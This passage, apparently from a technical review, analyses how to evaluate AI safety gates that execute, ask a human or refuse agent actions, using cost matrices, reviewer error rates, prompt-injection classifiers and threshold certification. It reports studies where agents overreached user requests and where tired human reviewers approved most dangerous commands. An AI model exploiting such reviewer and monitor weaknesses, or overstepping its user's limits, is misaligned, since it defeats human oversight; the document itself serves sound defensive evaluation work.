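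Reviewers did better in two smaller studies that measured both kinds of reviewer error. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, had 80 volunteers make 12 decisions each, half of them on malicious requests. Some requests looked harmless on their own, such as sending a file to an approved recipient, but the agent had built the file from data the user had said not to share. People approved 55.0% of the malicious requests with a conventional prompt and 24.2% with an interface that repeated the user's restriction and stated the combined effect of the agent's steps. A plain chronological log brought the figure down to 32.5%, so most of the improvement came from showing the relevant history. The difference between the log and the fuller interface could be chance, as only 20 people used each interface.

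In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) studied 113 people from outside the software industry. They supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. Those who decided on each action individually blocked 59.6% of the actions that overreached and allowed 94.1% of the required ones.

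The next table applies the eBay costs to these reviewers.

| Reviewer | Harmful blocked | Harmless blocked | J | Chance of harm at which asking is best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 100% | 0% | 1.00 | 0.5% to 50% |
| Anthropic's testers | 13.6% | 0% (assumed) | 0.14 | never |
| Hossain and colleagues, conventional prompt | 45.0% | 8.3% | 0.37 | never |
| Yan, approval of every action | 59.6% | 5.9% | 0.54 | 0.94% to 1.07% |
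| Hossain and colleagues, best interface | 75.8% | 14.2% | 0.62 | 0.84% to 1.43% |

Asking even the best of these human reviewers is worthwhile only within a narrow range of harm probabilities. If an action has a 10% chance of harm, blocking it has an expected loss of 0.9. Asking has an expected loss of 3.0, of which 2.4 comes from harmful actions that the reviewer would approve. The eBay costs are too severe for Yan's study, where the unwanted actions included buying a $25 lounge pass. A lower H would widen the range. The median decision took 33 seconds with the best interface and 16 with the conventional prompt, so improving d may also raise C.

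The formula treats d and C as fixed, but both can change with the number of questions. Anthropic's testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. A simulation in *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) assumed a reviewer who is perfect for the first 25 questions and then gets steadily worse. When the gate sent that reviewer all 125 actions, 57% of the dangerous ones got through, compared with 42% when it sent only 64% of the actions. The size of that effect depends on how quickly the reviewer is assumed to tire, which Turan did not measure in people. C can rise when one person supervises several agents, because *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) shows that each question can delay the answers other agents need.

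Fewer questions don't guarantee more careful answers, however. Another group in Yan's study set rules in advance, such as "never delete anything" or "ask before spending money". They received 10.9 prompts on average instead of 18. Yet they approved 66.8% of the unwanted actions they were asked about, compared with 40.3% among people who saw every action. The comparison is imperfect because the rule-setters saw only actions for which they had chosen "ask".

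An operator can measure d directly by adding known-bad requests to the approval stream and counting how many the reviewers catch, as *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends. The operator also needs g, which requires checking a sample of the requests that reviewers refuse and a sample of those they approve.

### The eBay experiment

Lan and colleagues tested a gate and reviewer together on prompt injection, in which text such as a web page or email contains instructions meant to hijack a model. Their gates judged inputs instead of actions but had the same three choices. The test set had 47,611 examples from four benchmarks, and 41,981 of them (88.2%) were attacks. The three gates were Jev, the commercial model from the phishing test, and two sizes of Llama Prompt Guard 2, a small classifier built to detect such attacks.

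The reviewer was another model, GPT-5.5. Lan and colleagues set it to avoid misses, so it blocked any input to which it assigned at least a 5.3% probability of being an attack. On the 1,000 examples they used to choose this threshold, it missed no attacks but blocked 98.6% of the harmless inputs. Its J was therefore 0.014, so consulting it was almost the same as blocking, except that each consultation carried a penalty of 0.5.

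They then sent the reviewer more and more inputs, starting with those the gate was least sure about, until the combined system missed at most 1% of attacks. To reach that point, all three gates had to send more than 91.8% of inputs to the reviewer.

| Gate | Sent to the reviewer | Attacks missed | Harmless inputs blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt Guard 2, larger | 91.89% | 0.998% | 40.55% |
| Prompt Guard 2, smaller | 92.45% | 0.998% | 43.69% |
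| Jev | 92.55% | 0.943% | 45.84% |

The gates needed so much review because many of their errors were confident, and a procedure that starts with the uncertain cases reaches confident errors last. At a threshold of 50%, Jev alone missed 64.9% of attacks, and both versions of Prompt Guard missed more than 90%. The larger Prompt Guard assigned an average attack probability of about 1% to the attacks it missed.

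Lan and colleagues found these crossing points on the test set itself, and present them as a description of the results, not as thresholds for anyone to deploy. They also report a "normalised cost" of 1.387, 1.394 and 1.349 for the three systems. We can rebuild it as a cost per input:

100 × π × miss rate + 1 × (1 − π) × false-block rate + 0.5 × share reviewed.

| | Misses | False blocks | Reviews | Total |
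|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt Guard 2, larger | 0.880 | 0.048 | 0.459 | 1.387 |
| Prompt Guard 2, smaller | 0.880 | 0.052 | 0.462 | 1.394 |
| Jev | 0.831 | 0.054 | 0.463 | 1.348 |
| Perfect reviewer for every input | 0 | 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| Block everything | 0 | 0.118 | 0 | 0.118 |

Blocking everything incurs less than a tenth of the total penalty of any of the three systems, and less than a quarter of the penalty of having a perfect reviewer check every input. Only 11.8% of the inputs are harmless, so blocking them all adds little to the penalty on this test set, while each of the roughly 400 attacks that a system misses adds as much as 100 false blocks.

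### What the mix of examples does to the result

This result depends almost entirely on the share of attacks. Suppose 1% of inputs were attacks and the system with the larger Prompt Guard kept its error rates. The average loss per input would then be 0.010 from misses and 0.401 from false blocks. The share of inputs needing review would change too, but reviews can't add more than 0.5, so the total would be at most 0.91. The system would therefore be better than blocking everything, with a loss of 0.99, or allowing everything, with a loss of 1.00. If only 0.1% of inputs were attacks, allowing everything would be better, because its loss would be 0.10, while the system's false blocks alone would add up to about 0.41.

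| Assumed share of attacks | Larger Prompt Guard with reviewer | Block everything | Allow everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 88.2% (the test set) | 1.387 | 0.118 | 88.2 |
| 1% | 0.41 to 0.91 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| 0.1% | 0.41 to 0.91 | 0.999 | 0.10 |

A test set made up mostly of attacks is useful for measuring a miss rate because it gives the classifier many chances to miss. But a cost calculated on it describes a service where nearly nine in ten inputs are attacks. Lan and colleagues warn against applying their cost results to a deployment and describe the cost values as illustrative. If the test set's attacks and harmless inputs resemble an operator's own, the operator can still combine the miss and false-block rates with a realistic base rate of attacks to estimate their own costs. They would also need the share of attacks sent for review and the share of harmless inputs sent for review, neither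 of which the paper reports.

### A worked matrix for execute, ask and refuse

In *CATWAY*, Derner (2026) built a gate for robots that take instructions in ordinary language. The gate chooses whether to execute an instruction, ask the person to clarify it or refuse it. An instruction can be clear, ambiguous, infeasible or unsafe, so the matrix has four columns.

| | Clear | Ambiguous | Infeasible | Unsafe |
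|---|---|---|---|---|
| Execute | 0 | 5 | 3 | 20 |
| Ask | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Refuse | 4 | 3 | 0 | 0 |

If an instruction is either clear or unsafe, with probability p of being unsafe, then executing it has an expected loss of 20p, asking 1 + p, and refusing 4(1 − p). The gate should therefore execute when p is below 1/19 (5.3%), refuse when p is above 3/5 (60%), and ask in between. If the instruction is either clear or ambiguous, the gate should never refuse, because asking has a lower loss than refusing in either case.

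Asking about an unsafe instruction costs 2, not 1, because the person may insist and the robot may then comply. Derner notes that this matches a robot that executes a confirmed unsafe instruction one time in 20, since 1 + 20/20 = 2. Derner also tests raising the cost of executing an unsafe instruction (H) from 20 to 100, but leaves the 2 unchanged. The gate then asks more often, and its refusal threshold stays at 60%. If the robot still complied one time in 20, the 2 should have risen to 6, and the refusal threshold should have fallen to 33%. An operator who raises H therefore also has to update the cost of asking about an unsafe instruction.

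CATWAY estimates the four probabilities by having a language model classify the instruction ten times and rate its ambiguity, infeasibility and risk. A regression fitted on 432 household instructions combines the answers. Derner tested it on 441 other household instructions with three small models, each with and without a reasoning step. The average loss per instruction was 0.28, compared with 0.57 when the models were given the same loss values and made the choice themselves, and 0.83 when the models were only told to decide. Based on the published counts, the average loss would have been 1.02 if the models had asked a person every time.

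CATWAY executed none of the 142 unsafe instructions in the household and new-domain tests. In 852 decisions, one kind of prompt executed four unsafe instructions and the other executed one, so most of CATWAY's reduction in cost came from avoiding less serious errors. CATWAY also executed fewer of the clear household instructions, 72% compared with 92% for the simple prompt. On instructions for other kinds of robot, stating the costs in the prompt did about as well as CATWAY for four of the six model configurations, and needed one model call per decision instead of eleven.

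A simpler counterpart to the fitted regression, which used only the ten votes, shows why an ask option needs finely graded scores. The votes were usually unanimous, and in two configurations even a unanimous "clear" left just enough doubt to make asking the best choice, so this version never executed a clear instruction there. The main results are also weak evidence about real conversations, because the scripted replies either resolved the ambiguity or confirmed the instruction.

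### Why F1 can't score the third decision

F1 requires every decision to be a block or an allow, so anyone calculating it for a gate that can also ask a person has to decide how to count the questions. In a hypothetical variation on the earlier example of 1,000 actions, the gate blocks 20 harmful actions and allows 10 harmful and 910 harmless ones. It asks about the other 60, of which 20 are harmful.

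| How the 60 questions count | F1 |
|---|---|
| As blocks | 0.62 |
| As allowed actions | 0.57 |
| Left out | 0.80 |
| By the final outcome, with a perfect reviewer | 0.89 |
| By the final outcome, with a reviewer like Anthropic's testers | 0.62 |

Leaving questions out of the F1 calculation rewards a gate for asking about every difficult action. Counting final outcomes is the most sensible of these options, but it ignores the reviewer's time. In the eBay experiment, the system with the larger Prompt Guard has an F1 of 0.97 on final outcomes. Blocking everything has a slightly lower F1, 0.94, but costs less than a tenth as much.

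Adding "ask" as a third class doesn't solve the problem for most gates, because an agent's action is either harmful or harmless, and asking is a response to not knowing which. CATWAY's test set does include instructions for which asking is the right answer. Even where a third class makes sense, though, F1 would not reflect the difference in harm between a needless question and an unsafe execution.

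A utility matrix needs only the extra row for asking and the reviewer's error rates. If the loss is 10 for a miss, 1 for a false block and 0.5 for a question, the gate in the invented example has a total loss of 130 with a perfect reviewer and 303 with a reviewer like Anthropic's testers. Blocking the 60 doubtful actions without asking would give a loss of 140.

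## How should gates be compared when the costs are uncertain or disputed?

The best argument for F1 on public benchmarks is that it doesn't require anyone to choose costs. Every calculation with a utility matrix needs a value for r, and readers of a public benchmark don't all use the same one. If each paper chose its own costs, readers couldn't compare papers, and developers could pick costs that ranked their own gate first. Anyone can calculate F1 from yes/no verdicts, and gates tested on the same data get scores on the same scale.

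Readers can't work out from F1 how many errors of each kind a gate made. The table shows three invented gates on a test set like the one in the first example, with 50 harmful and 950 harmless actions. All three have an F1 of 0.615. Losses are in units of one false block.

| Misses | False blocks | Loss at r = 1 | Loss at r = 10 | Loss at r = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 58 | 60 | 78 | 258 |
| 10 | 40 | 50 | 140 | 1,040 |
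| 18 | 22 | 40 | 202 | 1,822 |

A reader with an r of 10 should choose the gate with 2 misses, and a reader with an r of 1 should choose the one with 18. The two error counts are as easy to compare across papers as F1, and they let both readers choose the right gate.

Drummond and Holte (2005), in *Cost Curves*, object to every single-number score because a classifier can make two kinds of error in any combination, so one number must lose information. They acknowledge that researchers like such scores for making it easy to count wins and losses and name a best method, but the scores don't show the circumstances in which each classifier wins.

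A benchmark that publishes both error rates keeps its results comparable without choosing a cost ratio r. Readers who are unsure of r or disagree about it still need a way to rank gates from those rates.

### Net benefit and decision curves

To allow for patients with different thresholds, Vickers and Elkin's *Decision curve analysis* evaluates a medical model at a whole range of them. The measure is called net benefit. For a gate that has judged n actions, it is

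net benefit = TP/n − (FP/n) × t/(1 − t),

where t is the threshold probability. Since t/(1 − t) equals 1/r, the formula counts the harmful actions blocked and subtracts one for every r false blocks.

The gate in the first example blocked 40 harmful and 40 harmless actions out of 1,000. At r = 10, its net benefit is 0.040 − 0.040/10 = 0.036, the same as that of a gate that blocks 36 harmful actions per 1,000 and no harmless ones. Allowing everything gives a net benefit of 0, and blocking everything gives 0.050 − 0.950/10 = −0.045.

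At any one value of r, net benefit ranks gates exactly as a utility matrix does, because it equals the base rate minus the expected loss measured in misses. A decision curve plots net benefit across a range of thresholds, next to the curves for allowing everything and blocking everything. If one gate has the highest curve at every threshold that users might reasonably hold, it is the best choice for all of them, even if they disagree on r.

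For a gate that outputs scores, the number of blocked actions changes along the curve because each user applies their own threshold to the scores. Poor calibration therefore lowers the curve. *Evaluating utility of clinical prediction models* (Millard, Sperrin and colleagues, 2025) suggests adding a second curve that shows the net benefit the same model would have with perfect calibration. The gap between the two curves shows how much a developer could gain by rescaling the scores alone. A gate that outputs only yes or no has the same error counts at every threshold, and only the weight on its false blocks changes.

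### Cost curves

A decision curve assumes a known base rate. Drummond and Holte's cost curves handle uncertainty about the base rate and the costs together. The horizontal axis is

x = πH / (πH + (1 − π)B).

The denominator is the expected loss of a gate that gets every action wrong, and x is the share of that loss that comes from misses. The vertical axis shows a gate's expected loss as a fraction of that worst-case loss. For a gate with miss rate m and false-block rate f, this fraction is m·x + f·(1 − x), a straight line from f at x = 0 to m at x = 1.

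For the two versions of Claude Code's auto mode, the line for stage 1 alone runs from 0.085 to 0.066, and the line for the full pipeline from 0.004 to 0.17. They cross at x = 0.44, where πr/(1 − π) is 0.78. This crossing gives every break-even ratio calculated earlier, such as 77 at a base rate of 1%. Roughly, stage 1 alone suits operators who would rather block everything than allow everything, and the full pipeline suits most others.

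The plot shows the two trivial policies as diagonals, so a classifier that is worse than either is hard to overlook. Drummond and Holte approximately reproduced part of a published experiment that compared training methods at cost ratios of up to 10:1. On one of its datasets, decision trees from two of the methods did worse at 5:1 and 10:1 than a policy of always giving the same answer, so nobody should use those trees at those ratios, however they rank against each other.

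A team can rule out some gates before discussing costs. It can plot each gate's recall against its false-block rate, add the policies of blocking everything and allowing everything, and draw the upper convex hull (the line a taut string would follow over the top of the points). *Robust Classification for Imprecise Environments* proves that for any costs and any base rate, some point on the hull has the lowest expected loss, so the team can drop every gate below it.

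The vertical axis of a cost curve shows losses as a fraction of the worst case, so operators can't read from it how many hours or dollars they would lose to a gate's errors.

### The Brier score as an average over cost ratios

Some benchmarks need a single number for a leaderboard. If the gates output probabilities, the benchmark can use the Brier score, which averages a gate's losses over many cost ratios. It is the mean squared difference between the gate's probability that an action is harmful and the true label, which is 1 for a harmful action and 0 for a harmless one. A lower Brier score is better.

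This is an average loss across hypothetical users whose thresholds are spread evenly from 0 to 1. A user with threshold t loses t from a false block and 1 − t from a miss, which makes t the right threshold for that user.

- A harmless action has a score of s. Every user with a threshold up to s blocks it, and the average loss is the integral of t from 0 to s, or s²/2.
- A harmful action has a score of s. Every user with a threshold above s allows it, and the average loss is the integral of 1 − t from s to 1, or (1 − s)²/2.

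Both results are half the squared error, so the users' average loss is half the Brier score. In *Technical Note*, Hernández-Orallo, Flach and Ferri (2011) remove the factor of a half by making the two costs add up to 2. Flores and colleagues mistakenly omit the factor when they state the equality, although it appears in their proof. The omission doesn't affect any ranking.

An even spread over thresholds is a strange assumption for gates. Half of these imaginary users consider a false block worse than a miss, and only 1% have an r above 99. Values of r from 20 to 200 get about 4% of the weight. Log loss, another common score for probabilities, spreads the weight evenly over the logarithm of r, so ratios from 10 to 100 count as much as ratios from 1 to 10. That weighting suits gates better, but log loss becomes infinite if even one harmful action gets a score of 0.

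AUC-ROC also makes implicit assumptions about costs. The statistician David Hand showed that, for a calibrated model, AUC averages the loss over thresholds drawn from the model's own scores, a result that Flores and colleagues repeat. Comparing two gates by AUC therefore evaluates each under a different mix of costs, and F1 has the same problem.

Flores and colleagues' main new result is a Brier score limited to plausible thresholds, from a to b. The calculation has four steps:

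1. Raise every score below a to a, and lower every score above b to b.
2. Calculate the Brier score of the adjusted scores.
3. Subtract the Brier score that perfect predictions would get after the same adjustment.
4. Divide by b − a.

The adjustment removes only differences that would not change any user's decision. If r is between 20 and 200, the thresholds run from 0.5% to 4.8%, so users would make the same decision whether a gate scored an action at 60% or 90%.

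A test of the method used four models that predict breast cancer. Guidelines disagree about the risk at which a woman should take the preventive drug tamoxifen, with thresholds from 1.66% to 3%, or values of r from about 59 down to 32. One model had been tuned for a 2% threshold. It had the worst ordinary Brier score, at 0.0415 compared with 0.0263 for each of the others, but the best Brier score when limited to the disputed range, 18% lower than theirs.

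Few researchers use scores of this kind. Flores and colleagues had a language model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, read 2,610 conference papers from 2024 and list the measures they used. The most common measure at each conference, either accuracy or AUC-ROC, appeared in 56% to 79% of papers with binary classifiers, while fewer than 15% used the Brier score or a similar measure. F1 appeared in fewer than a quarter of papers, so it is much less of a shared standard in machine learning generally than in the literature on gates. The percentages are approximate because people checked only a handful of the model's answers.

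### The dispute over implausible costs

Assel, Sjoberg and Vickers (2017), in *The Brier score does not evaluate the clinical utility of diagnostic tests*, argue that doctors should not use the Brier score to choose between tests. In their main example, 20% of patients have a condition that is fatal if missed and easy to treat if found. They compare a highly sensitive test with a highly specific one.

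| | Sick patients found | Healthy patients cleared | Brier score (lower is better) | Net benefit at a 5% threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive test | 95% | 50% | 0.41 | 0.169 |
| Specific test | 50% | 95% | 0.14 | 0.098 |

The sensitive test is the right one here, but the specific test has the better Brier score. When a test answers only yes or no, and those answers count as probabilities of 1 and 0, the Brier score equals the error rate, which treats both kinds of error as equally bad. The two tests would be equally good at an r of 4, but a 5% threshold implies an r of 19.

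Flores and colleagues read this as an objection to averaging over thresholds that no doctor would use. Assel and colleagues instead argue that the Brier score depends on how common the condition is, and can favour the wrong test when the rarer outcome is the more serious one. Either way, limiting the range of thresholds fixes this example. With thresholds from 5% to 20%, Flores and colleagues get 0.12 for the sensitive test and 0.18 for the specific one, and their full ranking of eight tests and policies nearly matches the ranking by net benefit at 5%.

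However, their reproduction gives a well-calibrated model a worse ordinary Brier score (0.17) than a model that underestimates risk (0.15). That shouldn't happen if the two models rank patients identically, as they do in the original, so the simulated data probably differ from Assel and colleagues' data. This doesn't affect the comparison of the two yes/no tests, which depends only on the tests' error rates.

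Little disagreement remains once the range of thresholds is limited. Assel and colleagues themselves use the ordinary Brier score early in building a model, and they accept that net benefit requires a subjective judgment about which thresholds are reasonable. The limited Brier score requires the same judgment.

### Limits on error rates instead of costs

A team that can't agree on r can limit one error rate and minimise the other. Benchmarks do this when they report recall at a fixed false-block rate, such as 1%. Statisticians call this approach Neyman–Pearson classification and usually limit the more serious error. For a gate, that would mean allowing at most, say, 5% of harmful actions while minimising false blocks.

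In *GATE AI*, Goehausen and Sousa (2026) choose the detector threshold with the highest F1 among those that block at most 1% of harmless inputs. They set this limit because of alert fatigue, and say users start to ignore or bypass a detector above roughly that rate. The paper is a developer's test of its own product, which detects prompt injections and jailbreaks (attempts to talk a model out of its safety rules), on 12,111 examples from 16 public benchmarks.

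| Threshold | Recall | False-block rate | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest F1 within the 1% limit | 95.4% | 1.0% | 97.4% |
| Highest F1 without a limit | 98.9% | 4.2% | 98.7% |

The limit holds on average but not for every kind of input. On two sets containing only harmless examples, the false-block rates were 2.7% and 1.4%.

Choosing a limit on false blocks involves an implicit judgment about how bad they are relative to misses. The paper's figures imply that about 73% of the examples were attacks. On this test set, the limit therefore adds about 310 misses and removes about 104 false blocks, which makes sense only if a false block is at least three times as bad as a miss. If 1% of examples were attacks, the same change in threshold would remove about 90 false blocks for each miss it added, and the limit would suit an operator who considers a miss less than 90 times as bad as a false block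 (r below 90). At 0.1%, the figure would be about 900.

An equation in Drummond and Holte's paper gives the general conversion. Let S be the number of percentage points of recall that a gate would gain if its false-block rate rose by one point. The current threshold is the best one for an operator whose cost ratio is

r = (1 − π)/(π·S).

Suppose a gate is held to a 1% limit on false blocks, and allowing one more percentage point of false blocks would add two points of recall. At a base rate of 1%, the limit implies an r of 99/2, which means treating a miss as about 50 times as bad as a false block. An operator with a higher r should loosen the limit. The implied r depends on the gate and the base rate, so the same limit can imply different values for two gates. If a gate would have stayed under the limit anyway, the limit doesn't imply any value of r.

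Fixing one error rate also allows a comparison that needs no costs. If two gates have the same false-block rate, the one with fewer misses is better for every r. Goehausen and Sousa make such comparisons by adjusting their detector's threshold to match a competitor's published false-block rate. This is difficult because, in the competitors' results they reviewed, the false-block rate was the figure least often available, while F1 and recall were the most common. A published rate may also be higher than any operator would accept. On one benchmark, they compare their detector with the commercial detector Lakera Guard at a false-block rate of 29.5%.

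The paper's main table also reports matched comparisons selectively. For competitors other than Lakera, it includes a matched comparison only if the adjustment raises the score of the paper's own detector. The matched results for those competitors therefore make that detector look better than a complete set would.

### When a limit is easier to defend than a price

A limit is easiest to defend when it reflects a real constraint. Suppose a company's agents propose 10,000 actions a day and its reviewers can read 100 blocked ones. Flores and colleagues show that if the gate always blocks exactly 100, each additional harmful action among them means one fewer miss and one fewer false block, so the gate that catches the most harmful actions is best whatever the cost ratio r. In practice a gate can only approximate this, because it has to decide on each action as it comes, before it can know which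 100 will be the day's riskiest.

A limit also suits a promise to a client or regulator, because an auditor can test whether a gate misses fewer than 5% of harmful actions but can't test whether r is 50. If the stakes justify it, the test can include a formal statistical guarantee.

A limit set at a round number that nobody can justify has neither advantage, and it can determine the ranking by itself. In auto mode, a 10% limit on misses would rule out the full pipeline, and a 1% limit on false blocks would rule out using stage 1 alone. People who disagree about r will probably also disagree about which limit to adopt.

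### Reporting a ranking as a range

A benchmark can instead report the values of r for which each gate is better. The next table gives the net benefit per 10,000 actions for auto mode's two versions. It uses Anthropic's error rates and assumes a base rate of 1%. The unit is one harmful action blocked.

| Cost ratio r | Threshold | Stage 1 alone | Full pipeline | Block everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
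| 20 | 4.8% | 51.3 | 81.0 | −395 |
| 50 | 2.0% | 76.6 | 82.2 | −98 |
| 77 | 1.3% | 82.5 | 82.5 | −29 |
| 100 | 0.99% | 85.0 | 82.6 | 1 |
| 200 | 0.50% | 89.2 | 82.8 | 50.5 |

The two versions are equally good when one miss is as bad as about 77 false blocks. If r could plausibly be anywhere from 20 to 200, either version could be better, and the benchmark should report that the full pipeline is better below 77 and stage 1 alone is better above it. If the plausible range were 100 to 1,000, stage 1 alone would be better throughout. F1 doesn't show that the ranking depends on r, since at this base rate it strongly favours the full pipeline.

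The report should also state how much the break-even point changes with the base rate. The break-even point rises to about 155 if 0.5% of actions are harmful and falls to about 38 if 2% are. Anthropic's miss rates add further uncertainty because they are based on a small number of harmful actions.

Averaging over the range of r does not reliably settle an open ranking, because the result can depend on whether the leads are measured in misses or false blocks. In the table, the full pipeline leads by 30 misses at r = 20, while stage 1 leads by only 6 misses at r = 200, which seems to favour the full pipeline. Measured in false blocks, the full pipeline leads by 594 at r = 20 and stage 1 leads by 1,278 at r = 200, which seems to favour stage 1.

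Millard and colleagues explain that, at any one threshold, the same model always scores best on both net benefit and the loss behind the Brier score. As the threshold changes, net benefit keeps the cost of a miss fixed, while the Brier score keeps the sum of the costs of a miss and a false alarm fixed. An average over thresholds is meaningful only if the measure's assumption about costs fits the case.

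A single operator can often tell which assumption fits. Suppose a team knows that a false block takes three minutes and thinks the harm from a miss is equally likely to be anywhere from 20 to 200 times as large. The expected loss then depends only on the average ratio, 110. This is above 77, so the team should use stage 1 alone.

A benchmark's readers have no such shared unit, and which gate scores better can depend on how the benchmark weights the cost ratios, r. The limited Brier score weights thresholds evenly, which puts only 18% of the weight on ratios above 77, and the full pipeline's score is 38% lower (better) than stage 1's. Weighting values of r evenly puts 68% of the weight on ratios above 77, and stage 1 then has the lower average loss if the cost of a false block is held fixed.

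The break-even point doesn't depend on any of these choices. An operator who is sure only that r is above 77 can choose stage 1 at this base rate. Drummond and Holte quote the statisticians Adams and Hand as saying that a summary that averages over all possible ratios is worthless once the true ratio is known to lie on one side of the break-even point.

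## How can tuning a threshold on a validation set mislead?

After an operator chooses a cost ratio, a gate that outputs scores still needs a threshold. Operators often choose it by collecting a validation set of labelled actions, adding up the losses at every possible threshold, and keeping the threshold with the lowest total. That threshold usually does worse on new actions than on the validation set, a gap called selection optimism.

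The gap arises because every total depends partly on luck. A threshold can have a low total because it suits the gate, or because the validation set happens to contain few harmful actions that score just below it. Picking the threshold with the lowest total tends to select one with both advantages, but the second doesn't carry over to new actions.

### A few harmful examples decide the outcome

Suppose a validation set has 20 harmful and 2,000 harmless actions, and a miss is as bad as 100 false blocks. Tuning will then lower the threshold to catch one more harmful example whenever that raises the false-block rate by less than five percentage points (100 false blocks). A single low-scoring harmful example or a single wrong label can therefore move the threshold a long way.

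Weighting misses more heavily than false blocks also makes the totals noisier. Suppose a threshold has a true miss rate of 10% and a true false-block rate of 5%. If both errors counted equally, its expected total on this validation set would be 102, and chance would typically shift it by about 10, or 10%. At r = 100, where a miss counts 100 times as much as a false block, the expected total is 300 and the typical shift is about 135, or 45%. Nearly all of that noise comes from the 20 harmful examples.

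With a ratio this high, the search often sets the threshold at the score of the lowest-scoring harmful example, so the gate misses nothing in the validation set. Some new harmful actions will score lower, and the gate will miss them. If new harmful actions come from the same source as the 20 examples, the gate will miss 1 in 21 of them on average, or 4.8%. On another set of the same size, misses would add about 95 to the total, compared with 0 on the validation set.

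Results can vary widely around the average. A gate that misses 14% of harmful actions would still catch all 20 harmful examples about one time in 20, so catching all 20 doesn't rule out a miss rate near 14%. At that rate, misses would add 280 to the total.

### The same effect in medical tests

Leeflang and colleagues (2008) measured how much studies overstate a diagnostic test's accuracy when they choose its cutoff using their own data. If a test's true sensitivity (its recall) and specificity (the share of healthy people it clears) are both 84%, studies of 40 people will report about 90% for each, and studies of 200 people about 86%. More robust ways of choosing the cutoff reduced the bias, but they did worse when their assumptions failed.

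*Data-Driven Cutoff Selection for the Patient Health Questionnaire-9 Depression Screening Tool* repeated the exercise with samples from a large pooled dataset. In samples of 100 people, the sensitivity measured at the cutoff that looked best was too high by an average of 6.4 percentage points. The error fell to 2.2 points with 500 people and 1.8 with 1,000. Measured specificity stayed within about one point of its true value at every sample size, probably because most people in each sample were not depressed, so there were far more cases for measuring it. A gate's validation set usually has far more harmless actions than harmful ones, so its measured miss rate is likely to be more over-optimistic than its false-alarm rate.

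### How often chosen thresholds fall short

Brom and Weigang, whose gate accepts a model's answers or sends them to a person for review, also tested thresholds meant to let an operator promise that at least 95%, or in other tests 99%, of the accepted answers will be right. The simplest rule tries thresholds from the lowest up and keeps the first one at which the accepted answers in a validation sample reach the target.

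To test this rule, they treated a set of labelled examples as the whole population, drew thousands of validation samples from it, and measured each chosen threshold's true accuracy on the full set. A rule failed an evaluation if true accuracy was below the target in clearly more than 5% of draws. The simple rule failed in 147 of 190 evaluations. Learn then Test, which requires statistical evidence before accepting a threshold, failed in none.

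In the main experiment, the simple rule fell short of the target in 39% to 53% of draws wherever the target was hard enough to matter. The rate is near half because the search stops as soon as the measured accuracy reaches the target, so the true accuracy is about as likely to be slightly below the target as slightly above it.

Messoudi and Mansar (2026), in *Calibration and Risk-Budgeted Decisions with System One Models*, studied gates that must allow or block each input without escalating it. They set a budget for the share of allowed inputs that may be harmful, from 5% to 50%, and compared three ways of choosing the threshold. Their six datasets covered content moderation, agent safety and document filtering, where the more serious mistake is discarding a relevant document. The average overshoot in the table counts settings within budget as zero.

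| How the threshold is chosen | Settings measured | Over budget | Average overshoot | Largest overshoot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set equal to the budget | 250 | 42.0% | 7.1 points | 73.3 points |
| Fitted to validation examples | 209 | 51.7% | 1.2 points | 8.6 points |
| Learn then Test | 153 | 7.8% | 0.1 points | 3.5 points |

The first method relies on the scores being calibrated, in which case at most 5% of the inputs scored below 0.05 are harmful. It failed less often than fitting, but its failures were much larger, and poor calibration could make a threshold useless. Selection optimism made the fitted thresholds miss the budget about half the time, usually by a small amount.

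Learn then Test's advantage comes partly from excluding the settings where it returned no threshold. There were 129 of these out of 282, and they were presumably among the hardest.

### Learn then Test, step by step

Angelopoulos and colleagues devised Learn then Test as a general procedure for limiting a model's error rate. In Messoudi and Mansar's version, adapted here to a gate on actions, it works as follows:

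1. The operator sets a budget, such as "at most 5% of allowed actions may be harmful", and an acceptable chance of certifying a threshold that is over budget, such as 5%.
2. The operator lists candidate thresholds without looking at the validation examples, and orders them from the strictest to the loosest. The strictest is the lowest threshold, because it allows the fewest actions.
3. At the first candidate, the operator counts the validation actions that the gate would allow, N, and the harmful ones among them, K.
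4. A binomial calculation gives the probability of seeing K or fewer harmful actions among N if the true share were exactly at the budget.
5. If that probability is 5% or less, the candidate passes and the operator moves to the next one. At the first failure, the procedure stops.
6. The gate uses the loosest candidate that passed. If none did, it blocks everything.

The test in step 4 is strict. If a gate allows 100 validation actions and one is harmful, the probability is 3.7% and the candidate passes. If two are harmful, the probability is 11.8% and the candidate fails, even though the measured share of 2% is well below the budget. The simple rule would have accepted up to five harmful actions.

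Stopping at the first failure allows the operator to test many thresholds without raising the chance of a false certificate. The procedure can certify an over-budget candidate only if it passes the first one on the list whose true share of harmful actions is over budget, and the chance of passing that candidate is at most 5%.

Brom and Weigang also tested a Bayesian rule that checks every threshold and keeps the loosest one that passes, even if a stricter one failed. In 128 of the 190 evaluations, it let the gate decide more cases on average than Learn then Test did. It clearly violated its guarantee in one evaluation, and in six others the results were too close to tell whether it had.

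### How many examples a certificate needs

Too few allowed actions can't certify a threshold, even if none of them is harmful. With no harmful actions among N allowed ones, the probability in step 4 is (1 − budget)^N. For that to fall to 5%, a promise of 95% needs at least 59 allowed examples and a promise of 99% needs 299. The Bayesian rule needs 58 and 298. With 250 validation examples, no rule of this kind could certify any threshold at 99%. The simple rule still picked one, and in Brom and Weigang's tests the promise failed in 50% to 65% of splits.

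The same arithmetic applies to a limit on the miss rate, except that only harmful examples count. To certify a miss rate of at most 5%, an operator needs 59 harmful examples, and the gate must catch all of them. If 0.1% of actions are harmful, finding 59 in ordinary traffic would mean labelling about 59,000 actions. Anthropic's March figures for auto mode were based on 52 harmful actions. Even if the gate had caught all 52, an operator could not have certified a miss rate below 5.6%.

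### What the certificate gives up

The gate makes fewer decisions when the threshold is stricter. The table shows averages from Brom and Weigang's 190 evaluations. Jev is the commercial model from the phishing test, and Laya is the open one. "Fine-tuned" means that Brom and Weigang trained Laya further on labelled examples of the task.

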